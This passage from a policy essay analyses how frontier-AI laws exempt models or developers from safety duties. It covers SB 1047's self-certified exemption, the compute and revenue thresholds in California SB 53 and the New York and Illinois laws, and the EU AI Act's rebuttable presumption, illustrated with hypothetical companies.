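Daylami's other complaints don't depend on the catch-22. The bill didn't explain how close to a hazardous capability was too close, or how large a "reasonable margin for safety" had to be. Developers had to follow industry best practices that the industry was still working out. And a company officer had to swear, under penalty of perjury, to a degree of certainty that she thought "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". The June change to reasonable assurance partly addressed the complaint about certainty but left the margin for safety undefined.

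Removing the exemption didn't satisfy the Chamber, which wanted developers to have fewer duties. The committee had accepted its complaint about the exemption but then given developers more duties. The committee's amendments also deleted the clause about holding back from training, but kept the corresponding ban on use and release. In August, CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024) listed "the timing of training" among the concerns that recent amendments had touched on, but still urged legislators to vote no. Legislators amended the bill three more times after June 20, on July 3, August 19 and August 22, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, and the version that reached the governor still had no exemption.

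### Regulating uses instead of models

The Chamber also thought lawmakers should regulate high-risk applications of AI and not the technology itself, an objection that no change to the exemption could have met. Looking back on the bill in its *2025 Business Issues Privacy and Cybersecurity Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Chamber supported holding bad actors accountable for what they do, and added that existing law already did so. On this view, a developer has no duties merely because it trained a large model, so it has nothing to be exempted from.

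The *Floor Alert* compares the developer to a company that designs engines above a certain horsepower. CalChamber argued that it would be strange to make that company guarantee that nobody will ever build an unreasonably dangerous car around its engine, and then hold it liable for the car. Similarly, a third party could fine-tune a model on data about chemical or biological weapons that the original developer had never used. In the Chamber's view, that third party is more to blame than the developer and knows more about what is going to happen. The Chamber also argued that a law about expensive models would not cover a cheap, efficient model that can cause the same harm, while a law about the harmful act would cover both.

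The comparison exaggerates what the bill required as of August. That version required developers to take reasonable care, which falls well short of a guarantee, and it excluded harms that a developer had not caused or materially enabled by creating, storing, using or releasing its model. The Chamber asked whether it could ever be reasonable to proceed while some possibility of catastrophe remained. It could be under the ordinary legal meaning of reasonable care, since people routinely take reasonable care without removing every risk.

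A more serious difficulty is that punishing the user doesn't work well for harms of this size. Punishment works when the police can find the offender, the threat of it deters others, and the offender can pay for the damage. Someone willing to release a pathogen may not care about prison, and hardly anyone can pay $500 million. One of the harms in the bill also involved a model acting with little human oversight, in which case there may be no user who intended harm. The case for a law about uses is much stronger for fraud or harassment. A state can have both kinds of law, and California already has criminal laws against most of the acts the bill was meant to prevent.

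Some researchers opposed the bill, criticizing the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting and 'capability' assessment" in a statement that CalChamber (2024) reported in August. If they were right, the exemption was as much in trouble as the duties, because a developer that can't measure a capability can't honestly swear that its model lacks it. The committee's version had the same problem, because it required every developer to assess whether its model could cause a critical harm. Someone who thinks capability tests are worthless should want either no duties on models at all or duties that apply whatever the tests find.

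### What the removal cost

Some of the bill's supporters regretted the change, arguing that it made compliance notably more expensive without making anyone safer. They were especially sorry that developers behind the frontier could no longer claim an exemption before training. They still thought the bill would probably do more good than harm.

The three hypothetical companies show where the new costs would have fallen.

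| Company | Under the June 5 text | After the June 20 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Larch, at the frontier | Full duties during training; most of them end if its tests support an exemption | Full duties during training, and they continue whatever the tests find, though a weak model needs fewer safeguards |
| Fern, a year behind | If Larch's model is exempt, one sworn certification that compares the two models | Security, a shutdown mechanism and a protocol before training; its own assessment before release; a sworn certification every year |
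| Nettle, with a weather model | One sworn certification that compares its model with a weaker-than-average chatbot | The same as Fern |

Larch is hardly affected until its model is finished. Fern and Nettle go from one filing to the full duties, although nobody has much reason to think their models are dangerous. If Larch's model turned out to be hazardous and Fern had no other exempt model to compare with, Fern would have had the full duties under either version of the bill.

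In the committee's analysis, the Chamber of Progress argued that the bill favored the largest companies' models and their derivatives, and so discouraged newcomers from training their own. The exemption had reduced this problem for newcomers that were behind the leaders, since they could train a model from scratch by doing little more than comparing it with existing ones. Without the exemption, they had a stronger reason to fine-tune someone else's model.

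The cost threshold still helped some of the companies that lost the exemption. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, which discusses the version of the bill that added this threshold, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the exemption had done "an excellent job" of freeing harmless models and that people had repeatedly misrepresented it. He cited rough estimates by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that 10^26 FLOP would cost $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100 chips, and expected the price to fall below $100 million within the year. Mowshowitz hoped the cost threshold would change little in practice. He reasoned that a developer who trained a model with $100 million of compute in 2026 would be behind somebody's bigger model and could have claimed an exemption anyway.

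Once the exemption was gone, those companies could avoid coverage only by staying below the cost threshold, which is easier for some than for others. Fern's training run costs about $113 million, so its model would no longer be covered if the price of compute fell by about 11% before Fern started, or if Fern made the run about 11% smaller. Nettle would need prices to fall by about 56%. The removal therefore mattered most to companies that spent well over $100 million on a weak or narrow model, though these companies can usually afford a safety plan.

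### What it bought

Removing the exemption would have improved safety when developers misjudged their models, as they sometimes would have. Suppose Larch's testers miss a hazardous capability. Under the June 5 text, Larch could have claimed the exemption, relaxed its security and stayed silent if someone stole the weights. After the amendment, it would have had to keep the weights secure and report the theft within 72 hours. Similarly, proper security during training would matter a great deal if Fern's model turned out much stronger than Fern expected. The claim that the removal did nothing for safety is right about models that developers had judged correctly, because protecting a harmless model's weights from theft prevents no catastrophe.

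How much this is worth depends on how often developers would have been wrong. Suppose the extra duties cost Fern $2 million. They would pay for themselves if they reduced the probability of a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage by 0.4 percentage points. That seems too large a reduction to expect for a model known to be weaker than one that experts have tested thoroughly. It is less obviously too large for a model whose developer has only its own tests to rely on. A far smaller reduction in the probability of a pandemic would justify the cost. Uniform duties were therefore easier to defend for Larch than for Fern or Nettle, but the June amendment mostly added duties for Fern and Nettle.

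### Arguing that a model is harmless without an exemption

Under the final text, a developer could still have argued that its model was unable to cause a catastrophe. It would have made this argument in its safety and security protocol and again in its assessment before release. The protocol had to describe a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk, including after modifications. Several duties depended on the result. Security had to be "appropriate in light of the risks associated with the covered model", and safeguards at release also had to be appropriate.

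Nettle could have written in its protocol that its model produces forecasts from atmospheric measurements, and that its testers would check whether fine-tuning could adapt it to any other purpose. If they found no other purpose, Nettle could have released the model with almost no safeguards. Fern could have argued in its own protocol that its model would be weaker than Larch's and needed only moderate security during training. It would have made the same comparison to claim the exemption.

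Other duties, including the annual audit, applied however harmless the model was. Every developer needed a shutdown mechanism and a written protocol, which it had to review each year and publish in redacted form. It also had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and keep the records for as long as the model was available plus five years. A successful argument in the protocol only reduced some duties, and the developer had to revisit that argument every year.

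The argument was in one respect easier to win than the exemption had been, because the final text let developers take safeguards into account in their tests where appropriate, which the test for the exemption had not allowed. A company that kept its model on its own servers could therefore rely partly on its filters and its control over accounts.

The August amendments, many of which came from Anthropic, also reduced the legal risk of signing a wrong statement. They removed the penalty of perjury and replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care, as Mowshowitz explains in *Guide to SB 1047*. They also limited civil penalties to violations that led to actual harm or an imminent risk. An officer who carelessly called a dangerous model harmless in an annual statement would have faced less legal risk under this bill than one who did so in an exemption claim under the June 5 text. In exchange,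 the state would have had a published protocol and an auditor's report to check that statement against.

### Whether anyone revived the exemption

California did not bring the exemption back in SB 53, its 2025 bill on the same subject. In its analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the underlying problem more generally, quoting a warning from the *International AI Safety Report* that early measures based on limited evidence may prove unnecessary, while waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. An exemption is one way to resolve this dilemma.

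SB 53 instead relied on duties light enough to apply without judging whether a model is harmless. For example, any developer of a frontier model has to report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A developer that considers its model harmless still has to report. Other states and Congress took up many AI bills in 2025 and 2026, and one of them may include a self-certified exemption for individual models. Such an exemption is harder to justify when the duties are this light, because the developer of a harmless model gains less from it.

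## The legislature decides in advance: exemptions by size and type of developer

SB 53 exempts many developers from most of its duties, but it doesn't let anyone exempt a model for being harmless. The legislature set the exempt categories in advance, such as companies with revenue below a certain level, and New York and Illinois have since adopted nearly the same categories. Supporters of this approach think a developer should be able to find out which duties apply to it by counting its computing operations and checking last year's accounts, without companies or officials having to judge whether a particular model is dangerous.

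### The categories in California, New York and Illinois

Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 while complaining that it lacked "adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's law, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Its drafters borrowed heavily from the other two states, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

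All three statutes cover foundation models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and call them "frontier models" even if better models overtook them long ago. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks.

The developer of a covered model then owes either a few basic duties or the full set, depending on its revenue. It owes the full set if it is a "large frontier developer", meaning that it and its affiliates (companies under common control with it) had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Because the revenue threshold applies only to developers of covered models, it can only reduce a developer's duties.

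The July 2025 version of SB 53 still had only a compute threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) proposed adding a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening startups, and the enacted threshold is $500 million. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train, much like SB 1047, before lawmakers adopted California's definition.

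The table compares the enacted California text with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 FLOP | The same | The same |
| Revenue threshold for the full duties | More than $500 million | The same | The same |
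| Duties of large developers only | Publish and follow a safety framework; summarize risk assessments at each release; report to the state on risks from internal use; run an anonymous channel for staff | The same, without the staff channel; also file a disclosure statement every two years and share the regulator's costs | California's duties, with the framework due from 2028; also file a yearly disclosure statement, share the regulator's costs and, from 2028, pay for a yearly audit |
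| Universities | No exception | Accredited New York colleges and universities, for academic research on AI models; the Empire AI consortium | No exception, but government bodies seem to fall outside the definition of a developer |
| Federal rules accepted instead | For incident reporting | For incident reporting, with a copy to the state | For the whole act, if the federal rules require equivalent audits |
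| Who can change the thresholds | The legislature, on yearly advice from 2027 | The legislature, with possible advice from 2028 | The legislature, with possible advice from 2029 |

A smaller developer of a covered model still has to publish a short transparency report when it releases the model. The report gives the developer's website and a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, and the model's intended uses and any restrictions on use, but nothing about its dangers. The developer also has to report critical safety incidents and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

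However, the civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers. They go up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. A smaller developer that failed to report an incident would break the law but face no penalty under it. In California, though, its safety staff could sue if it retaliated against them for speaking up.

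### Research and government bodies

New York has the only explicit exception for universities. It covers accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models. New York also has an exception for Empire AI, a state-backed computing consortium for research institutions, without that limit.

Illinois has no research exception, but a developer must be a "person", and the definition of that word lists companies, associations and similar bodies and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". The law therefore probably covers private universities but not state universities. New York uses the same definition. SB 53 does not define "person", so it is less clear whether it applies to the University of California.

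All three laws also exempt some research through their definition of deployment. A developer owes a transparency report only when it deploys a model, and giving others access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment. Illinois adds "researching" to those purposes. A university could therefore share a model with another laboratory for study without publishing a report, but a large developer that did the same would still need a framework.

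SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government, an exception unrelated to research.

### Accepting federal rules instead

Legislators can also exempt a developer because another government already regulates it. California and New York do this only for incident reporting. A state office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it intends to follow the federal standard. If it follows that standard, it satisfies the state's reporting rule, and if it doesn't, it breaks state law.

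Illinois goes much further, because a developer could satisfy the entire act by following a designated federal rule. But that rule would have to match the state's incident reporting, address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way and require comparable independent audits. A cruder Illinois bill, SB 3444 (the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*), would have let the state's rules lapse once the federal government adopted "overlapping requirements", which might have been much weaker.

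The Illinois provision may have little to apply to for some time. The Hoover Institution (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that sought to override state AI laws, a March 2026 legislative framework that urged Congress to set a national standard, and a June 2026 order that set up a voluntary way for developers to share models with federal evaluators. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

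None of the three states counts compliance with foreign law, such as the EU's AI Act, toward compliance with its own. The thresholds also differ, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is above the EU's threshold but below the states'. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, warns that disagreements over definitions and scope may look small but have often delayed legislation.

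### The case for fixed categories

The main appeal of these exemptions is certainty. When California's Department of Technology recommends new definitions, SB 53 directs it to aim for ones that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that a developer can apply before training starts. SB 1047's exemption did poorly on all three for Larch, the hypothetical frontier company, and an outsider would have needed biologists to check Larch's claim. Revenue is a matter of ordinary accounting, and because SB 53 uses the previous year's figure, a company knows on January 1 which duties it has.

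Fixed categories are also cheap to administer. No official has to read test results to decide who is exempt, so a small office can run the system, and developers never have to wait for a ruling. Exemptions by size also help small firms. Suppose the full duties cost $2 million a year. That is 0.4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 20% for one that earns $10 million. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

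Simple categories are also easy for other states to copy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states anyway. A developer can work out its status under one law and get nearly the same answer under the other two. If each state instead ran its own test for hazardous capabilities, officials in different states could reach different conclusions about the same model.

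The obvious weakness of both thresholds is that they don't measure danger. Compute is at least related to capability, but revenue mostly shows whether a company can afford the duties. It is an imperfect measure even of that, because AI companies can raise and spend a great deal of investors' money before they sell much. SB 53 gives the Department of Technology the job of keeping the definition of a large developer aimed at "well-resourced" developers, a different group from those with high sales.

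### Regulating the company instead of the model

Some supporters of fixed categories think legislators picked the wrong ones. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a frontier AI law should apply to companies based on their own characteristics, regardless of the properties of any one model. They suggest a trigger such as a company's total yearly spending on AI research and development, or on compute.

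They accept the use of proxies, which are common in law, but argue that training compute is becoming a worse one. Their main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024, shortly before the veto of SB 1047. OpenAI trained o1 to reason before answering, and it does better on many tasks with more computing power for that reasoning. A threshold based on training compute doesn't count the computing power a model uses when it answers. OpenAI also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many leading models at coding and math although it almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

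Training compute is also getting harder to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the compute it used to generate artificial training data or to redo part of a failed run. If a model keeps learning after release, its training may never end. A covered model might also design a successor efficient enough to fall below the threshold. States could answer these questions differently even if their statutes look alike, and companies would have a reason to choose whichever count keeps them below the threshold.

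The three state laws count compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good outputs) or other material modification. They do not mention artificial data or failed runs, and they do not say how to count distillation, where a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. For example, a company might use 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train the large "teacher" model and 3 × 10^25 to train the small one. Neither model is over the threshold on its own, but including the teacher's compute brings the small model's total to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends including the teacher's compute and warns that narrower methods, such as leaving out discarded branches of training, would let developers hide much of their work from oversight.

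A company-based law avoids most of these questions, though accountants would still have to decide what counts as AI spending. It also suits risks that are not tied to a single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention the handling of secret algorithms and sabotage of critical safety systems by an insider. American law already regulates whole companies in banking and insurance, where products also change quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think the main purpose of frontier AI regulation, for now, is to help the public and the government learn about the risks, which is easier if the law covers everything a company builds.

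Their proposal is weak when a small company builds something dangerous. They describe frontier development as the work of five to ten American firms spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and as long as that is right, a spending threshold will cover the firms that matter. The o1-mini example fits their view well because a company with a huge research budget built that small model. The example would fit much less well if a company with a small budget could build a similar model by copying published methods.

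The state laws go only partway toward this approach, and SB 53 moved away from it during the legislative process. In the July 2025 version, a developer that had trained one model above 10^26 FLOP owed duties for all its foundation models, including small ones. Its safety protocol had to explain how, "if at all", it excluded models that the developer judged to pose no material catastrophic risk. This weakly resembled SB 1047's exemption, since the company judged its own model. The enacted law dropped the clause, which was less necessary because the framework and transparency reports now cover only models above the threshold. A large company can therefore release an equivalent of o1-mini without publishing a risk assessment. The protection for employees who raise concerns still applies to all of a covered company's foundation models.

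### Testing the categories

Three kinds of developer show how well the categories work: a low-revenue company with a highly capable model, a university above the compute threshold, and a large company with a weak model.

Suppose Larch has raised $2 billion from investors but earned $60 million last year. Its model, trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, is covered in all three states, but Larch is not a large developer in any of them. It publishes the languages its model supports and the uses it intends, but it need not say whether it tested for dangerous capabilities. If its testers find that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, Larch can still publish the weights. A large developer might also be able to, since none of the three laws bans dangerous releases outright. But it would have to follow its own published framework and summarize its findings.

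Larch loses this treatment if a company with high revenue controls it, because the law then adds the two companies' revenues together. An investor with only a minority stake does not affect Larch's status. Growth subjects Larch to the full duties only after a delay. If its revenue reaches $3 billion in 2027, it becomes a large developer on January 1, 2028, and by then its most dangerous release may be months old.

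The revenue threshold could produce a stranger result for a university. At 2024 prices, few universities could have afforded to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, but California wants to make large-scale computing easier for them to get. SB 53 also provides for planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster, within the University of California if possible, once the state funds it. Many big research universities take in far more than $500 million a year from tuition, grants and hospitals. If that income counts as gross revenue, a private university in California that trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would owe the full duties, while Larch, with a better model and more money to spend on AI, would not.

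The same university in New York would have no duties for academic research on AI models, not even to report a safety incident. Applying the exception takes some judgment, because building a model to study proteins may or may not count as research "regarding" AI models, and licensing that model to a drug company probably falls outside academic research. The model's danger is not a factor, however. A university based in another state does not get this exception for a model it runs in New York. In Illinois, a private university would have the full duties, most of them starting in 2028, while a public university could probably train an identical model with none.

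Finally, suppose Fern, whose model is about a year behind Larch's, belongs to a retailer with $20 billion in revenue. Fern trained its model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so it owes the full duties in every state and cannot escape them by proving that its model is weak. The duties are fairly light, at least in California, where Fern has to write a framework explaining how it would recognize a dangerous capability and can then report briefly that it found none. New York and Illinois also charge Fern a share of the regulator's costs, and Illinois requires the audit. If running the New York office cost $10 million a year and eight developers split the bill equally, Fern would pay $1.25 million a year, even though nobody is worried about its model.

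| Developer and model | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larch, low revenue, most capable model | Basic duties, no civil penalties | The same | The same |
| Private university with high revenue | Full duties | None for academic research by a New York university; otherwise full duties | Full duties, mostly from 2028 |
| Public university | Unclear | Probably none | Probably none |
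| Fern, owned by a large retailer, weak model | Full duties | Full duties and a share of costs | Full duties, a share of costs and the audit |
| Nettle, with a narrow weather model | None | None | None |

Nettle fares best because its weather model is not a foundation model. The company therefore has no duties, however much compute it used, and does not have to file a certificate to claim the exemption. This exemption by type of model works well for weather, but it would probably also cover a specialized model that designs proteins, which could be dangerous.

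Two other kinds of dangerous model also fall outside the laws. The first is a highly capable model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, which none of the laws covers. The second is a modified copy of an open-weight model. If a small group downloads a covered model and fine-tunes it on data about pathogens, the group has not itself used 10^26 FLOP, so on the most natural reading it is not a covered developer.

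The new laws cover Fern and exempt Larch, which is almost the reverse of what SB 1047 would have done. Under its June 5 text, Larch would have had full duties at least until it finished testing, and Fern could have avoided them with a sworn comparison if Larch's model proved harmless. Exempting Larch is a bigger mistake than covering Fern, which matters little when the duties are this light. The case for the revenue threshold therefore depends on companies like Larch being rare.

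### How quickly the categories go out of date

The compute threshold can become outdated if developers keep using more compute, because it would cover more and more models that are far behind the leaders. At the fourfold yearly growth that Heim and Koessler estimated, the largest models would have crossed the threshold of 10^26 FLOP in early 2026. Developers that use a tenth as much compute as the leaders would cross it about 20 months later, and those that use a hundredth would cross it about 20 months after that, in mid-2029. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 cites a projection that some models in 2030 will use 10,000 times as much compute as was typical of training in 2023. If the largest runs in 2023 used about 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would be a thousandth of the compute used in the largest runs in 2030.

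Adding the revenue threshold is better than using a compute threshold alone, because a small company that crosses the compute threshold takes on only the basic duties.

Methods that reach the same capability with less training compute have the opposite effect. They let capable models fall below the compute threshold, and the revenue threshold makes this problem worse. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in math and coding, although it came out only a few months later and probably took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Caputo (2025) sees growing evidence that developers will soon stop improving models mainly through ever larger initial training runs, with serious consequences for rules that depend on that approach. The state laws cover part of this change because they count reinforcement learning after the initial run. Ball and Ramakrishnan report estimates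 that such later training has grown from about 1% of a model's training compute to between 10% and 20%. But the laws do not count the compute a model uses to answer questions, or account for the savings from better methods.

Whether the revenue threshold works depends mainly on what a company earning less than $500 million can build. Suppose the cost of matching a given capability halves every year. A model that costs $400 million today would cost $50 million in three years, and a company well below the threshold could pay for it. The threshold would then no longer separate companies that can build such a model from companies that cannot, even though $500 million would look as sensible a figure as before.

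Open-weight developers matter most here because nobody can recall their models. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, nearly all the other frontier companies had replicated o1's approach by July 2025, including DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its weights. The Assembly committee's analysis that month listed DeepSeek's R1 among current frontier models, alongside OpenAI's o3. This shows that an open-weight developer could adopt a major new method within ten months, though not that R1 was as good as o3.

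Legislatures are slower than that. Suppose a leading company discovers in March 2027 that its latest model gives real help in making a biological weapon, and California wants to extend the full duties to smaller developers of comparable models. The Department of Technology's next recommendations are due by January 1, 2028. If legislators pass a bill in September 2028, it would normally take effect in January 2029, 22 months after the discovery. By then, an open-weight model one year behind the leader would have been available for ten months. Legislators could pass an urgent bill sooner, but they would have to notice the problem first.

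### Who can change the thresholds

No agency in the three states has clear authority to change the thresholds. New York's financial regulator can write rules to carry out the act and consider additional reporting requirements, but the act does not expressly let it change the definitions. Illinois has the weakest arrangement for review. Its emergency management agency must report every year from 2029 and include any "recommended updates". An earlier bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 3312, 2026), would have directed the state's technology department to review the definitions specifically.

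The agreement among the states makes their rules harder to loosen than to tighten. If California decided that 10^26 FLOP had become too low and raised its threshold to 10^27, a developer operating nationwide would still have to obey the New York and Illinois laws. All three legislatures would have to act to give that developer relief, but any one of them could tighten the rules for almost everyone. A state that acted alone would also give up some of the uniformity that made the categories attractive.

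California considered a more flexible system in the July 2025 version of SB 53, which would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027 and update the definition every year. Wiener credited the idea to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom had commissioned after his veto. But the attorney general could not have added developers with fewer resources or those well behind the frontier. If such developers turned out to be dangerous, the attorney general would have had to send the legislature a proposal and wait for a new law.

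The enacted version removed the attorney general's power and left the Department of Technology with an advisory role. The legislature acknowledged the gap this leaves in SB 53's findings, writing that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

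## A regulator decides: the EU AI Act and other application systems

In the EU, a regulator can release an individual model from the heaviest duties without a new law. The AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk" and uses a compute threshold to identify them. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue to the European Commission, the EU's executive, that the model is an exception. The developer has to persuade the Commission, which decides mainly through its AI Office.

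Fern, the hypothetical company with a weak model and a rich parent, could at least ask for relief under this system, which it can't do in California, New York or Illinois. Larch couldn't exempt itself by filing a sworn statement, as it could have under SB 1047. But officials have to study and answer every claim, and a small office may get more than it can handle.

### The presumption and how a developer rebuts it

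*Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. This presumption is rebuttable, meaning that it holds unless the developer proves otherwise. The developer of a model with systemic risk has to assess and reduce those risks, test the model, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

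The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission can therefore correct a compute threshold both when it covers a model it shouldn't and when it misses one it should, whereas SB 1047's exemption could correct only the first error.

Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that its model will pass it. With the notification, it may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception that presents no systemic risks. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it must reject them.

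The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explains how the Commission will apply these rules. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They tell developers to estimate their compute before the main training run begins, so a developer may have to notify the Commission before it has a model. In the notification, the developer gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains the calculation.

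A developer that wants an exception should include the benchmark results it has or expects, and it may use scaling laws to forecast them. The Commission also strongly advises including other facts that affect capability, such as the model's design, training data and the tools it will use. The developer must produce the evidence, and the Commission will check whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. A developer would therefore lose if the evidence were equally strong on both sides, whereas under SB 1047 the state would have had to prove the developer wrong.

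### Measuring distance from the frontier

Under the guidelines, the main way for a developer to get an exception is to show that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the developer has to show that its model is less capable than those models, but not that it is unable to help someone build a weapon.

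Fern could try this. The Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, so Fern's training run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 15 times the threshold, would count against it. But Fern could forecast benchmark scores well below those of Larch's model. Neither the Act nor the guidelines specify how far behind a model has to be, or how many models count as the most advanced. If a dozen companies had models within a year of the best one, the Commission could reasonably decide either way on whether Fern's model was among the most advanced.

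Larch can't use this route because its model is the most advanced in the world. It could argue that the model presents no systemic risk despite its capabilities, and the guidelines leave some room for that argument. However, Larch can't base the argument on its safeguards. In the Commission's view, a model with good filters still poses systemic risks that the developer has to keep managing, although the filters count toward meeting the duties. Larch would have to show that the model itself is harmless in many areas, because systemic risk in the Act includes serious effects on public health, security and fundamental rights.

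Nettle doesn't need an exception. The guidelines use a weather model as an example of a model that isn't general-purpose, however much compute its developer used. A specialized protein-design model probably wouldn't count as general-purpose either, which leaves the same gap as in the American state laws.

Because the test is relative, a dangerous model can come to qualify for an exception. Under the guidelines, the level of high-impact capabilities isn't fixed and is expected to change over time. Suppose that in 2027 the leading models can give real help to someone making a biological weapon, and in 2029 a small company trains an equally capable model. The new model might by then be far enough behind the leaders to qualify, although it could do as much damage as the 2027 models. An attacker might still choose it over the leading models, because those may run behind safeguards on their developers'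 servers, while the small company may publish its model's weights. The Commission could still designate the model under its other power if it noticed the danger in time.

Exceptions may also become easier to justify as the threshold ages. When the Act entered into force in August 2024, the most advanced models were trained with roughly 10^25 FLOP, so a model over the threshold was nearly always among the most advanced, and exceptions would have been rare. On Heim and Koessler's growth estimate, the largest models now use more than ten times as much compute, so the developer of a model just over the threshold may have a good case for an exception. If the threshold doesn't change, more and more developers will be in that position.

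### What happens while a claim is pending

A claim doesn't suspend the developer's duties, which begin when the model meets the condition for systemic risk. Under the compute presumption, Larch would reach that point only 5% of the way through its training run. The developer would then have to comply while waiting for an answer to its claim.

If the Commission plans to reject a claim, it sends the developer a draft decision and lets the developer see the Commission's file and respond. The final decision must give reasons either way. The developer owes the extra duties during the months it waits for a decision. A rejection confirms those duties, while an acceptance lifts them only from the day the developer is told. Even then, the developer still owes the ordinary duties for general-purpose models, such as having a copyright policy.

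Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision, and the guidelines' description of the procedure doesn't add one. A slow decision costs the developer money but doesn't leave the public unprotected. It also doesn't delay the model's release, because a developer that meets the full duties can release the model while the claim is pending.

After an acceptance, the developer has to notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the Commission turns out to have relied on seriously incomplete or wrong information. The Commission can then reverse its decision. The duty to notify lasts as long as the exception does, whereas SB 1047's June text allowed for corrections mainly in the first 30 days after training.

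The weakest part of the procedure is its timing. Article 52 lets a developer present its arguments for an exception "with its notification", which may be due before training starts, when the developer has only forecasts. Suppose a company expects its model to match the most advanced ones and notifies the Commission without claiming an exception, but the model turns out less capable than expected. The company now has much better evidence, but unlike SB 1047, neither the Act nor the guidelines expressly give it a second chance to make its case.

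The Act allows reassessment only for models that the Commission has designated. Their developers must wait six months after the designation to request it, and another six months after each refusal. Each request must give objective, detailed and new reasons. A developer that failed to rebut the compute presumption cannot request reassessment under Article 52, though it could presumably go to court.

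The Commission's powers to enforce these duties began on August 2, 2026, so it has had little time to set precedents. Its first decisions may also be hard for outsiders to see. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but Article 52 doesn't require it to publish the exceptions it grants or its reasons. Developers deciding whether to claim an exception would benefit from reading earlier decisions, even with trade secrets removed.

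### Lighter routes that leave the judgment to developers

EU law also contains several easier ways to reduce a developer's duties, and in most of them the developer makes the judgment itself.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary code that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter lets a developer do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025 or have gone through the code's full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The developer must also know the reference model well, and there must be no other good reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable.

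The new model then has to pass three tests:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- On relevant, up-to-date benchmarks that are quick to run, the new model scores no higher than the reference model on any of them, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may ignore small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- There are no known differences between the models, and no other reasons, that would suggest a material increase in risk.

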